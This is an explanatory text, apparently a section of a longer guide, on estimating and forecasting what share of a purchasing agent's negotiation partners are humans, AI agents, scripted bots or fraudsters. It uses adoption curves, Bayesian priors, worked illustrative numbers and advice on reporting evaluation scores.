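Futures markets, where traders agree on a price for goods or securities to be delivered later, can be used to test the product rule because their records show whether each side of a trade came from an automated system. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), written by two employees of the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), compares the two years to October 2016 with the two years that followed. Most of the automated systems it covers would count as scripted bots under the definitions used here.

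Automated systems can be on either side of a trade, so if trading partners were matched at random, the share of trades with automation on both sides would equal the square of the automated share. The first figure in each cell of the table is for the earlier period. The second and fourth columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Contract | Automated share of volume | Square of that share | Both sides automated | Automated share of an automated trader's partners |
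|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 45.7%, 52.5% | 20.9%, 27.6% | 23.1%, 29.0% | 51%, 55% |
| Crude oil | 60.4%, 69.4% | 36.5%, 48.2% | 38.1%, 49.9% | 63%, 72% |
| S&P 500 (E-mini) | 70.3%, 72.9% | 49.4%, 53.1% | 50.6%, 55.3% | 72%, 76% |
| Silver | 54.1%, 67.1% | 29.3%, 45.0% | 36.0%, 51.5% | 67%, 77% |

For the first three contracts, the rule is off by about two points at most, and part of that gap comes from trades made outside the electronic market, which the totals include. For silver, it is off by six or seven points, so automated traders there met each other more often than they would by chance. The rule may fit a purchasing agent's market less well, because the agent picks its suppliers, while an exchange matches orders without regard to who placed them.

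Automation may not rise smoothly towards 100%. In the same records, the automated share of trading in the NASDAQ 100 contract fell from 77.1% to 74.0%. The share rose by less than two points in foreign exchange, which was already 82.7% automated, and from 54.1% to 67.6% in metals. It also varied by type of trade. Automated systems accounted for 77% of ordinary trading in the S&P 500 contract but only 32% of spread trading, which combines several contracts in one deal. A manufacturer might likewise find that agents sell standard bolts long before they sell custom castings.

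### Fitting an S-curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few non-users remain. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve. If p is the share of adopters, the odds are p / (1 − p), and on a logistic curve the natural logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every month.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. By July 2026 the survey's figure was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the 18% stands for November, the projection works as follows:

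1. At 18%, the log odds are ln(0.18 / 0.82) = −1.516.
2. At 22%, they are ln(0.22 / 0.78) = −1.266.
3. The rise of 0.251 over eight months is 0.0313 a month.
4. At 50%, the log odds are zero, so the remaining 1.266 takes 1.266 / 0.0313 = 40 months.

Half of firms would then use AI by about November 2029. If the last figure had been 21%, step 4 would give 55 months, and if it had been 23%, 31 months. A change of one percentage point therefore moves the date by at least nine months. The survey's readings varied between 17% and 20% from December to May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Fitting the curve to every reading instead of two would make the date less sensitive to any one of them.

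However, more data at this early stage wouldn't reveal much about where adoption will level off. The calculation assumes that every firm eventually adopts. If adoption levels off at 60%, the same two figures imply that it reaches 50% about 57 months after July 2026. If it levels off at 40%, it never reaches 50%.

Encounters in which both parties are agents would take even longer to reach half of the total. Each side would have to be 71% agents, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If both sides started at 22% and grew at the rate above, that would take 68 months.

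An estimator also has to check that the survey question stayed the same. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking whether they used it in any business function. About 9% of firms said yes to the old question in mid-2025, and 18% said yes to the new one in November. Anyone who treated the two sets of answers as one series would have projected 50% by about September 2026.

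Adoption can also stall. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that, weighted by firms' employment, the share of American workers using AI fell one percentage point, to 11%, under the old survey question. The share fell most sharply in companies with more than 250 employees.

### Using AI is not the same as fielding agents

A firm that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts as using AI, but its buyers still deal with people. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme, who don't represent small firms in general (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Of their businesses, 86% used AI, but only 18% used agentic AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). That 18% includes businesses whose agents do bookkeeping or other internal work and never contact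 a customer.

The choice of survey matters about as much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census estimate that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, 41% of whom used generative AI for work. Weighting firms by employment raises the Census figure to 32%, because large firms adopt sooner. The weighted figure is probably closer to the share of AI-using suppliers a purchasing agent would meet, since large suppliers handle more orders.

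AI adoption also differs by sector. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that about 14% of retail businesses used AI in May and that wholesalers also trailed the national rate. At the monthly rate calculated above, a sector at 14% would need 58 months to reach 50%, a year and a half longer than one at 22%. The retail figure is also hard to reconcile with Salesforce's estimate that a third of retailers have shopping agents, since only about a seventh use AI at all. Salesforce's estimate probably refers to larger retailers, while the Census Bureau counts businesses of every size equally.

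For the purchasing agent, then, the Census curve can at best indicate how fast the mix will change. The starting level has to come from the share of the agent's own encounters in which a language model set the terms.

### How past forecasts turned out

In March 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that AI bots could generate more web traffic than humans by 2027 (OECD, *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027*, 2026). In June he announced in a post that bots had already passed humans (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). He wrote that he had first expected this at the end of 2027, then revised his estimate to early 2027.

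The March forecast came true early if we count page requests from all bots, but it was about AI bots, and there is little sign that it has come true for them. By June 2026 bots made most requests for web pages, though not most requests overall. AI bots had made only a small part of page requests in 2025.

Below the quotation, FlowingData says bots made up only 30% of traffic nine months earlier and asks whether they will reach 90% in 2027. The 30% matches Cloudflare's share of all requests in the third quarter of 2025, so the blog was probably comparing a share of all requests with a share of page requests. A logistic curve through these two mismatched figures reaches 90% in about 15 months, while one through the shares of all requests (30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 and 35.5% a year later) takes about 11 years.

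Forecasts of agent-mediated buying have mostly come from consultancies and vendors, and some can't be checked against outcomes. Gartner's *20% of Inbound Customer Service Contact Volume Will Come From Machine Customers* (2023) predicted that share for 2026. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, defined machine customers broadly enough to include smart devices that report their own faults. About two years later, CX Today's *50% of CEOs Have or Plan to Develop a Strategy* noted that no official data showed whether the forecast was on course. The 20% figure looks too high given that few consumers have let an agent buy even once, but this comparison is inconclusive because purchases aren't service contacts.

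Salesforce forecast that AI would influence one in five orders in the 2026 holiday season, and afterwards reported 23%, according to Sostav's *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей* (2026). "Influence" includes recommendations that a person read before buying. Salesforce also expected AI-influenced sales in the last week of November to grow by 13% and total online sales by 6%, to $357 billion. Those rates imply that AI already influenced about 20% of sales in 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly as good. Salesforce's traffic forecast was less accurate, since it expected 20% of the season's shopping traffic to be non-human and the figure on Thanksgiving Day was 30%.

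Much of the growth in AI traffic that vendors report comes from people who follow a link from a chatbot and then shop for themselves, rather than from agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) puts the annual rise in AI traffic to American retail sites at 91%, and KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* gives Salesforce's figure as 67%.

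Firms' own plans have a better record. About 9% of American firms said at the beginning of 2025 that they would use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual share by the end of June was in line with that. In the survey round that began in November 2025, firms expected to reach 22% within six months. The share was 19.8% in early May and 22% in July, so they were late by a couple of months at most. The manufacturer can ask its suppliers whether they plan to let an agent negotiate with customers in the next six months, though the answers will be of little use for projecting the mix in 2029.

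### Feedbacks that bend the curve

A smooth curve assumes that the forces behind adoption stay the same as agents spread. Several of them will probably change.

Osmonbekov reports that companies including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash have launched command-line tools for agents, and that about a quarter of developers design their APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) mainly for agents. An analyst quoted in the same article expects better access to attract more agents, which would in turn justify further improvements in access. This trend should lower the human share of the purchasing agent's partners. It won't necessarily raise the share of language models, since a program with a fixed price list may handle the agent's requests.

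Sellers may also copy rivals who seem to profit from agents. Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with shopping agents increased their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. Before the season, Salesforce had claimed that such brands grew seven times as fast. Neither figure shows that the agents caused the growth, because successful retailers can better afford them, but such claims may still persuade sellers.

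Customers who dislike dealing with machines, however, slow the spread of sales agents overall. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers, and 87% said that companies using generative AI for customer service must offer access to a person. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 23% of small firms gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. But the purchasing agent may still meet fewer people, because a supplier could keep its sales representatives for human buyers and send every automated enquiry to its own agent. People who dislike arguing with a sales agent may also delegate the argument to an agent of their own, which raises a in response to b.

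Agents can also choose whom they deal with. Suppose the purchasing agent contacts suppliers with sales agents w times as often as other suppliers, perhaps because they answer within seconds. Agents then make up

w × b / (w × b + 1 − b)

of its partners. With b at 10% and w at 3, the share is 25%. If sales agents turned out to be tougher negotiators and w fell to 0.5, it would be about 5%. An update to the purchasing agent's instructions could therefore change its mix more than a year of adoption among suppliers. The log shows w directly, as long as the manufacturer also knows which suppliers it could have contacted.

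The share of malicious partners should rise as agents gain the ability to make payments, because attackers go where they can steal money. The increase will probably come in sudden jumps rather than in step with adoption.

The split between an agent's own copies and rival models can change faster than their combined total. Meta's Muse became fully available only in September 2026. In late November, the fraud-prevention company Forter attributed 53% of AI agent orders to it, according to a headline in Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). An S-curve for all agents together would not have shown this shift.

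### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast may change what suppliers do. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, and Perdomo and colleagues founded the field that studies it, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Such a prediction can be self-fulfilling or self-negating (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Perdomo and colleagues defined a prediction as *performatively stable* if it best fits the outcomes that follow when people act on it, and worked out when repeated retraining leads to such a prediction.

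Suppose 20% of suppliers will deploy sales agents regardless of any forecast, and each percentage point in a widely read forecast leads another 0.5% of suppliers to do so. If f is the forecast, the outcome is 20% + 0.5 × f. A forecast of 20% leads to an outcome of 30%, and a revised forecast of 30% leads to 35%. Further revisions approach 40%, the only forecast that matches its outcome.

Revising the forecast doesn't always help. Suppose instead that suppliers who expect their rivals to automate keep human staff to stand out, so that the outcome is 80% − 1.2 × f for a forecast of f. A forecast of 40% then produces 32%, a forecast of 32% produces 41.6%, and the swings keep growing. The stable forecast is about 36%, but a forecaster who only corrects last year's error never reaches it. Revisions settle only if a change in the forecast changes the outcome by a smaller amount.

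Developers can start the same process without publishing anything, by tuning an agent to today's partners. Agent A in the first illustrative table does well against human sales staff. If thousands of manufacturers buy it for that reason, suppliers will lose money on human negotiators and have a reason to replace them with sales agents. A is weak against most of those agents. If the mix moves in a straight line from today's shares to the table's later shares, B overtakes A once language models make up about 44% of encounters.

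Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this limits forecasting. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that a predictor can shape social outcomes and still predict them reliably. It also shows that such a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests while having the highest possible expected loss under the conditions it creates. A developer whose forecasts of the mix keep coming true may therefore still have chosen a bad agent for the market the developer helped create.

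### Scenarios with triggers and dates

Because the speed, the ceiling and the feedbacks are all uncertain, two or three scenarios are more honest than one curve. The estimator can build them in five steps:

1. Start from the latest measured mix of the agent itself, not from a national adoption rate.
2. Pick a date that matters for a decision, such as the end of a contract.
3. Write down a complete mix for each scenario on that date, with shares that add up to 1.
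4. Give each scenario a trigger, meaning an observation that would show it is happening, and a date for checking. The trigger must name the measure and its source, so that nobody can argue afterwards about what it meant.
5. Calculate the weighted score of each agent in every scenario. If the same agent wins in all of them, no further projection is necessary.

The table shows the projected mix for the purchasing agent from December 2026, when language models make up 10% of its encounters. All its numbers are illustrative. In the steady scenario, the log odds rise at the Census rate of 0.0313 a month. In the fast scenario, they rise about three times as quickly, which produces the later mix in the first illustrative table.

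| Scenario | Trigger | Language models, December 2027 | Language models, December 2028 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Under 12% in the log sample of December 2027 | 10% | 10% | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Steady | 12% to 20% in that sample | 14% | 19% | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Fast | Over 20% in that sample, or a large parts marketplace gives every supplier a sales agent before then | 27% | 55% | 70.0 | 71.9 |

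A sample of 1,000 encounters has a margin of error of about two points at these levels, and more if encounters cluster by supplier. It would barely distinguish the stall scenario from the steady one, but the manufacturer doesn't need to tell them apart because A scores best in both. It would easily identify the fast scenario a year before December 2028, the date the scores are for.

The marketplace trigger is there because one company's decision could change thousands of suppliers at once, long before a yearly sample detected the change. Progress on payments would be another sensible trigger. The analyst in Osmonbekov's article argues that agents can't fully take part in the online economy until somebody solves payments and liability.

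An event that makes the old estimate of the malicious share obsolete, such as the disclosure of a weakness, can trigger a new estimate without a fixed date. The estimated split between copies of the agent itself and rival models also needs a trigger, such as more than a tenth of suppliers adopting a new model within a quarter.

Based on these numbers, the manufacturer should buy A but avoid a contract that ties it to A beyond the end of 2027. In the fast scenario, B is only 1.9 points better than A in December 2028, so the manufacturer would lose little at first by switching late.

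## Combining the sources into one estimate and using it

To finish the purchasing agent's estimate, suppose the manufacturer draws 2,000 encounters at random from the agent's log in December 2026. Two people label them by hand and ask every supplier with a sales agent which model it runs on. They count 1,400 encounters with humans, 100 with copies of the agent, 100 with rival models, 380 with scripted bots and 20 with malicious actors. All the numbers for this agent are illustrative.

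### Intervals for the counts

The usual interval, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for a class as rare as malicious actors. The Wilson interval works better for small counts. With p for the class's share of the sample, n for the sample size and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Class | Count | Share | 95% interval | Interval with clustering | A's score minus B's |
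|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1,400 | 70% | 68.0% to 72.0% | 66.7% to 73.1% | +8 |
| Own copies | 100 | 5% | 4.1% to 6.0% | 3.7% to 6.8% | +20 |
| Rival models | 100 | 5% | 4.1% to 6.0% | 3.7% to 6.8% | −15 |
| Scripted bots | 380 | 19% | 17.3% to 20.8% | 16.4% to 21.9% | 0 |
| Malicious actors | 20 | 1% | 0.65% to 1.5% | 0.5% to 2.0% | −30 |

The column with clustering assumes that the encounters come from 400 suppliers, five from each, with a correlation of 0.4 between encounters with the same supplier. The variance then grows by a factor of 2.6, so the 2,000 encounters give only as much information as 769 independent ones. If a detector had assigned the labels, the estimator would also have to correct the counts for the detector's errors.

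### Outside data as imaginary encounters

Market shares and platform records can supplement the sample through a *Dirichlet prior*, a starting guess written as a number of imaginary encounters in each class. The estimator adds them to the real ones:

share of a class = (real + imaginary encounters in the class) / (all real + all imaginary encounters).

A common neutral choice is half an imaginary encounter per class, which keeps a class with no cases from getting a share of exactly zero. To include another source, the estimator multiplies that source's counts by a discount between 0 and 1 and adds them. Statisticians call this a *power prior*. *Bayesian predictive inference when integrating a non-probability sample and a probability sample* (2023) uses it to combine a random sample with a non-random one, which is also the manufacturer's situation, and warns against letting the borrowed data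 dominate.

The discount should depend on how much the source's population differs from the agent's. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for it. The difference D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a list of shares is

D = sum over classes of (source's share × ln(source's share / agent's share)).

If the source has N records and there are k classes, the number E of encounters it should count for follows from

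1/E = 1/N + 2D/(k − 1).

However large N becomes, E can't exceed (k − 1)/2D.

Suppose a parts marketplace publishes 5,000 encounters, of which 50% are with humans, 8% with the agent's own model, 12% with rival models, 29% with scripted bots and 1% with malicious actors. This mix has a D of 0.097 when compared with the hand-labelled mix, so the 5,000 records should count for about 20 encounters. Adding them at that weight lowers the estimated human share from 70% to 69.7%, while adding them at full weight would lower it to 55.7%.

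Market shares usually deserve just as little weight. Suppose a worldwide survey gives the agent's model 30% of the market, while half of the suppliers' sales agents run on it. Reznik uses the same two percentages in an example, where the cap on the source's weight is six encounters. For a source with 1,000 records, he calculated a total prediction error over 4,096 later observations of 67.4 at full weight and 3.2 with the best discount. In the previous comparison of market shares, Anthropic's share ranged from 5.5% to 49%. If a source gave 5.5% and the true share were 49%, the source would deserve the weight of about one encounter.

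A survey given the weight of six encounters can still help early on. If only 20 suppliers have answered and ten use the agent's model, the survey and the neutral half-counts lower the estimate from 50% to 46%. After 200 answers, they change it by less than one percentage point.

The weak point is D, which depends on the agent's true mix, the quantity being estimated. Reznik suggests estimating D from the spread between several earlier sources, but leaves open how to estimate it within the same procedure. A rough value is good enough, because doubling the best discount makes the estimate only slightly worse. By his formula, borrowing ten times too much does nearly five times as much harm as borrowing ten times too little, so when in doubt it is safer to discount more. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes another option, a mixture of the informative prior and a vague one, in which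 the new data determine how much weight the outside source keeps.

The agent's own labels also go out of date. The formula applies to them if last year's sample is treated as the outside source. If language models grow from 10% to 14% of encounters in a year, as in the steady scenario, last year's labels are worth at most about 70 encounters for estimating the language-model share. If they grow to 27%, as in the fast scenario, the labels are worth about six.

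### Which shares decide the purchase

To compare the two versions of the purchasing agent, the manufacturer needs only the differences in the last column of the table:

A's lead = 8 × humans + 20 × own copies − 15 × rival models − 30 × malicious actors,

with each class entered as a share between 0 and 1. Today the lead is 5.6 + 1.0 − 0.75 − 0.3 = 5.55 points.

Both agents score 70 against scripted bots, so the share of scripted bots affects A's lead only by reducing the share of other partners. One more percentage point of scripted bots lowers A's lead by 0.08 points if they replace humans and raises it by 0.15 points if they replace rival models.

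Sampling error in the shares hardly affects the result, leaving A's lead between 5.2 and 5.9 points, or between 5.0 and 6.1 after allowing for clustering. The test scores are a larger source of error. If each agent's score against humans is an average over 100 test negotiations, and single results have a standard deviation of 20 points, this alone gives A's lead a margin of error of 3.9 points. The manufacturer would therefore gain more from further test negotiations with sales staff than from labelling another 2,000 encounters.

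Under the later mix from the first illustrative table, A's lead is −1.9 points. Let t be the distance travelled along a straight line from today's mix to the later one, from 0 to 1. The lead is then

5.55 − 7.45 × t,

which reaches zero at t = 0.74. The agents tie about 74% of the way, when the mix is 36% humans, 12% own copies, 31% rival models, 18% scripted bots and 2.5% malicious actors. The evaluator therefore doesn't need an exact forecast, only a judgement on whether the mix will pass this point while the agent is in use. It would do so around July 2028 in the fast scenario and early in 2032 in the steady one.

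Even if the mix passes the tie point, A may still be the right purchase. In the fast scenario, A is behind for the last five months of 2028, but its average lead over the two years from December 2026 is about 2.4 points, assuming an equal number of encounters each month. Switching at the tie point is worthwhile if it costs less than keeping the weaker agent for the remaining months.

As the comparison of market shares showed, the tie point also depends on what share of the language models are copies of A rather than rival models. We assumed 27%, but under the later mix A would stay ahead if the share were above 37%. Asking suppliers which model they run on therefore becomes worthwhile once language models are common, though the answer would not change today's purchase.

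### Three ways to report the result

The manufacturer could report one weighted score for each agent, 77.0 for A and 71.5 for B. This gives buyers a direct answer, which they can later compare with the average result of real orders. But a single score doesn't show how much each type of partner contributes to it. B's score barely changes between today's mix and the later one, even though the contribution from humans falls from 50.4 points to 18.0 and the contribution from rival models rises from 3.8 to 30.0. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a similar case in which an average changed by less than one percentage point, although scores on individual items changed by nearly seven on average.

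A pooled score may also not match any real situation. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Family, Wrong Skill*, tested how often search tools for agent skills return a skill that conflicts with the request. Across all queries, the rate for four tools was 34% to 39%. It was 74% to 88% on queries taken from existing tasks and 10% to 12% on queries written to a controlled pattern. The controlled queries make up 63% of the total, which keeps the pooled rate low. The same tools would have a pooled rate between 42% and 50% if the two kinds of query were equally common and there were no others.

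Reporting results as a range over all plausible mixes avoids committing to one set of weights, so nobody can choose the mix that favours a product. The range should be for the difference between the agents, because their separate ranges across the scenarios overlap (70.0 to 77.0 for A and 71.5 to 71.9 for B), which wrongly suggests that nothing can be concluded about any particular mix.

For December 2027, suppose language models make up 10% to 27% of encounters, malicious actors 0.5% to 3%, scripted bots 19%, and humans the rest. Suppose also that 5.5% to 49% of the language models are copies of A. A's lead is largest and smallest when the shares are at their limits, so we only need to check combinations of those limits. They put A between 0.4 points behind and 5.7 points ahead. A falls behind only if language models and malicious actors are both near their upper limits and fewer than one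 in ten language models is a copy of A. The manufacturer's suppliers put the share of copies at one in two, so A is unlikely to fall behind.

The drawback is that somebody still has to decide which mixes are plausible. If every mix were allowed, A's score could be anything from 20 to 90. A range also gives no probabilities, and readers may assume its ends are as likely as its middle.

The evaluator can instead publish scores by class and leave the weights to the reader. This suits a developer with many customers, since a parts buyer and a hotel chain meet different partners. The scores also stay valid when the mix changes, as long as the partners within each class stay similar. *Rigor in AI* (2025) argues for such breakdowns because aggregate figures can hide rare phenomena. A class of malicious actors that makes up 1% of partners is an example. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*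 (2026) compares averages weighted by frequency, averages that count groups equally, and reports of the worst group. It finds that none of them is correct in every case and recommends choosing according to the claim the evaluator wants to make.

However, readers who don't have their own weights are likely to average the classes equally, which puts B ahead when it should be behind in today's market. Scores for rare classes may also be based on few tests, so they need their own margins of error.

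For a manufacturer choosing its own agent, the weighted score is the best headline, as long as the tie point is reported next to it. A developer should lead with the scores by class and add one or two worked mixes to show customers how to apply those scores. Either way, readers need to know where the weights came from. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators explain any weighting, or the lack of it, and list which sources of uncertainty they considered and which they left out.

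### The mix as an agent's starting belief

The agent itself can use the mix during an encounter. It starts with the share of each class as a probability and updates it after each message by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a class ∝ old probability × chance that a partner of this class would send this message.

Suppose 20% of malicious actors announce new bank details in their first message, but only 0.2% of honest partners do. If an agent assumes that 1% of partners are malicious, such a message raises its estimated probability of fraud to 50%. The probability rises to 9% if the agent assumes 0.1%, and to 96% if it assumes one in five, as in an equal mix. An agent that assumed an equal mix would therefore distrust many honest suppliers who had changed banks.

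The starting belief usually matters less as messages accumulate, but it can still affect results long after the agent has identified its partner. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested this in 78 repeated games with two players and two options each. They gave their agent ten strategies that its opponent might follow, including the true one, and compared ten ways of setting the starting probabilities. Some opponents followed a generated strategy for 100 rounds, and others learned from play over 10,000 rounds.

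The agent often identified its opponent's strategy within three to five rounds and usually in under 20. Even so, its starting beliefs had statistically significant effects on long-run payoffs in many cases. Different beliefs led to different opening moves, and the opponent adapted to those moves, which changed the rest of the game. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect, because the agent could recover from a bad opening, and sometimes increased it. Similarly, a purchasing agent that opens with a low offer because it expects a scripted bot could spoil a long relationship with a human sales representative, even if it realizes by the second email that she is human.

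The true mix may not always be the best starting belief. In the same experiments, Albrecht and colleagues generated the opponents' strategies at random, so equal probabilities were roughly accurate. Yet the agent earned consistently higher payoffs when its starting belief favoured strategies against which it could earn a lot. The researchers suggest that this optimism leads to opening moves that steer the game towards good outcomes, and that the agent quickly corrects its mistake if the opponent turns out to be different. Where fraud is possible, one optimistic opening could be expensive, so the measured mix is the safer default.

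In these games the agent's list always included the true strategy, but a real partner may belong to no class the agent knows. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) therefore adds a statistical test, run during the encounter, of whether the partner's actions fit the hypothesized behaviour at all. Bayes' rule in its simple form also assumes that the partner stays the same. When a supplier's chatbot hands over to a person, the earlier messages are evidence about the chatbot, so the agent should return to its starting belief or close to it.

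Language models don't reliably do this updating by themselves. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three openly available models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, to read each model's estimate of its opponent's type. In repeated games, these estimates at first changed much as Bayes' rule requires, but by round 10 the correlation with Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. The models also used these estimates poorly. In about 95% of games, the best reply to a model's own internal estimate would have earned more than its actual play.

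*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) presents an agent that calculates the probabilities in a separate step and passes them to the language model that plans. This addresses how the probabilities are updated, but perhaps not whether the model uses them well. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote a model's internal estimates into its prompt, its choices changed a great deal but did not consistently earn more. Larger models may do better, so the manufacturer should test its agent with and without the mix in its instructions before relying on the mix.

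Sometimes even a skilled agent can't tell which class of partner it faces, because the evidence fits several. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) points out that different opponents can behave identically over a ten-round history. If two classes would have sent the same messages with the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, so the agent's belief about them depends entirely on the mix.

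### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

A sudden jump in the shares may come from a change in the detector. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, improved its bot detection in March 2025 and again in late June 2026. Both updates lowered the reported number of human page views by reclassifying some of them as automated. In *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026), the foundation says human readership is declining but gives no yearly figure. It discards detailed logs to protect readers' privacy, so it can't apply its latest detection method to traffic more than 90 days old.

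An earlier correction went better because the records still existed. heise online's *Wikipedia* describes how new analysis methods revealed that some visits first attributed to people came from bots designed to evade detection. An operator that must delete its logs can instead run the old and new detectors side by side for a month. The difference between their results shows how much of the jump comes from changing detectors.

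Totals that depend on a few accounts are another warning sign. To check for this, the estimator can remove the largest partner and recalculate the shares. If one supplier accounts for 80 of the purchasing agent's 200 encounters with language models, removing it lowers the language-model share from 10% to about 6%. The original figure is still correct for last quarter, but it could change as soon as that supplier changes its software or loses the contract.

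A rise in unidentified partners can hide a real change in the mix. The Wikimedia Foundation reports that a growing share of its probably human page views lacks information on where the reader came from. Some of these views may come through apps or privacy tools, and some may be automated. If the share of the purchasing agent's cases labeled "cannot tell" grows from 2% to 8%, leaving those cases out assumes that they resemble the rest, but a new kind of sales agent may have caused the growth. If language models make up 10% of the identified 92%, their true share is anywhere from 9.2% to 17.2%, depending on how many of the unidentified partners are also language models.

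### Checks and a revision date

The estimator can test the estimate by predicting next month's mix before anyone labels it. If the estimate puts language models at 10% of encounters and the manufacturer labels 500 encounters in January, it should find about 50 with language models. Allowing for chance in both samples, the count should fall between 35 and 65 in 19 months out of 20, or between 26 and 74 with the clustering assumed earlier. With five classes, at least one will fall outside its range by chance in more than 1 month out of 20. The estimator therefore has reason to look closer after a single miss and to revise the estimate after two in the same direction.

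To score the whole mix, the estimator can take the negative logarithm of the share predicted for each encounter's actual class and average the results. The expected score is lowest when the predicted shares match the true ones. Under today's mix, that minimum is 0.91, while predicting an equal split among the five classes scores 1.61. A projection is useful only if it scores lower than repeating last month's mix.

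Good predictions don't prove that the labels are right, because a detector that labels every copy of the agent as a rival model will still predict its own future output very well. The manufacturer therefore needs to relabel a sample independently, for example by calling 50 suppliers and asking who or what set the terms. It should also mix some encounters from a year ago, with the old labels removed, into the new ones it gives its labellers. If they now label the old messages differently, some of the apparent change in the mix comes from a change in how they label.

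The estimate also needs an expiry date, which can be based on how fast the mix is changing and how far it is from the tie point. In the fast scenario, a sample is worth only about 110 encounters after three months, so the manufacturer would need new labels every quarter. It can sample once a year as long as language models stay near 10%, because the agents tie only at about 44%. Once a sample contains more than 20% language models, the manufacturer should switch to quarterly samples and ask suppliers again which models they use.
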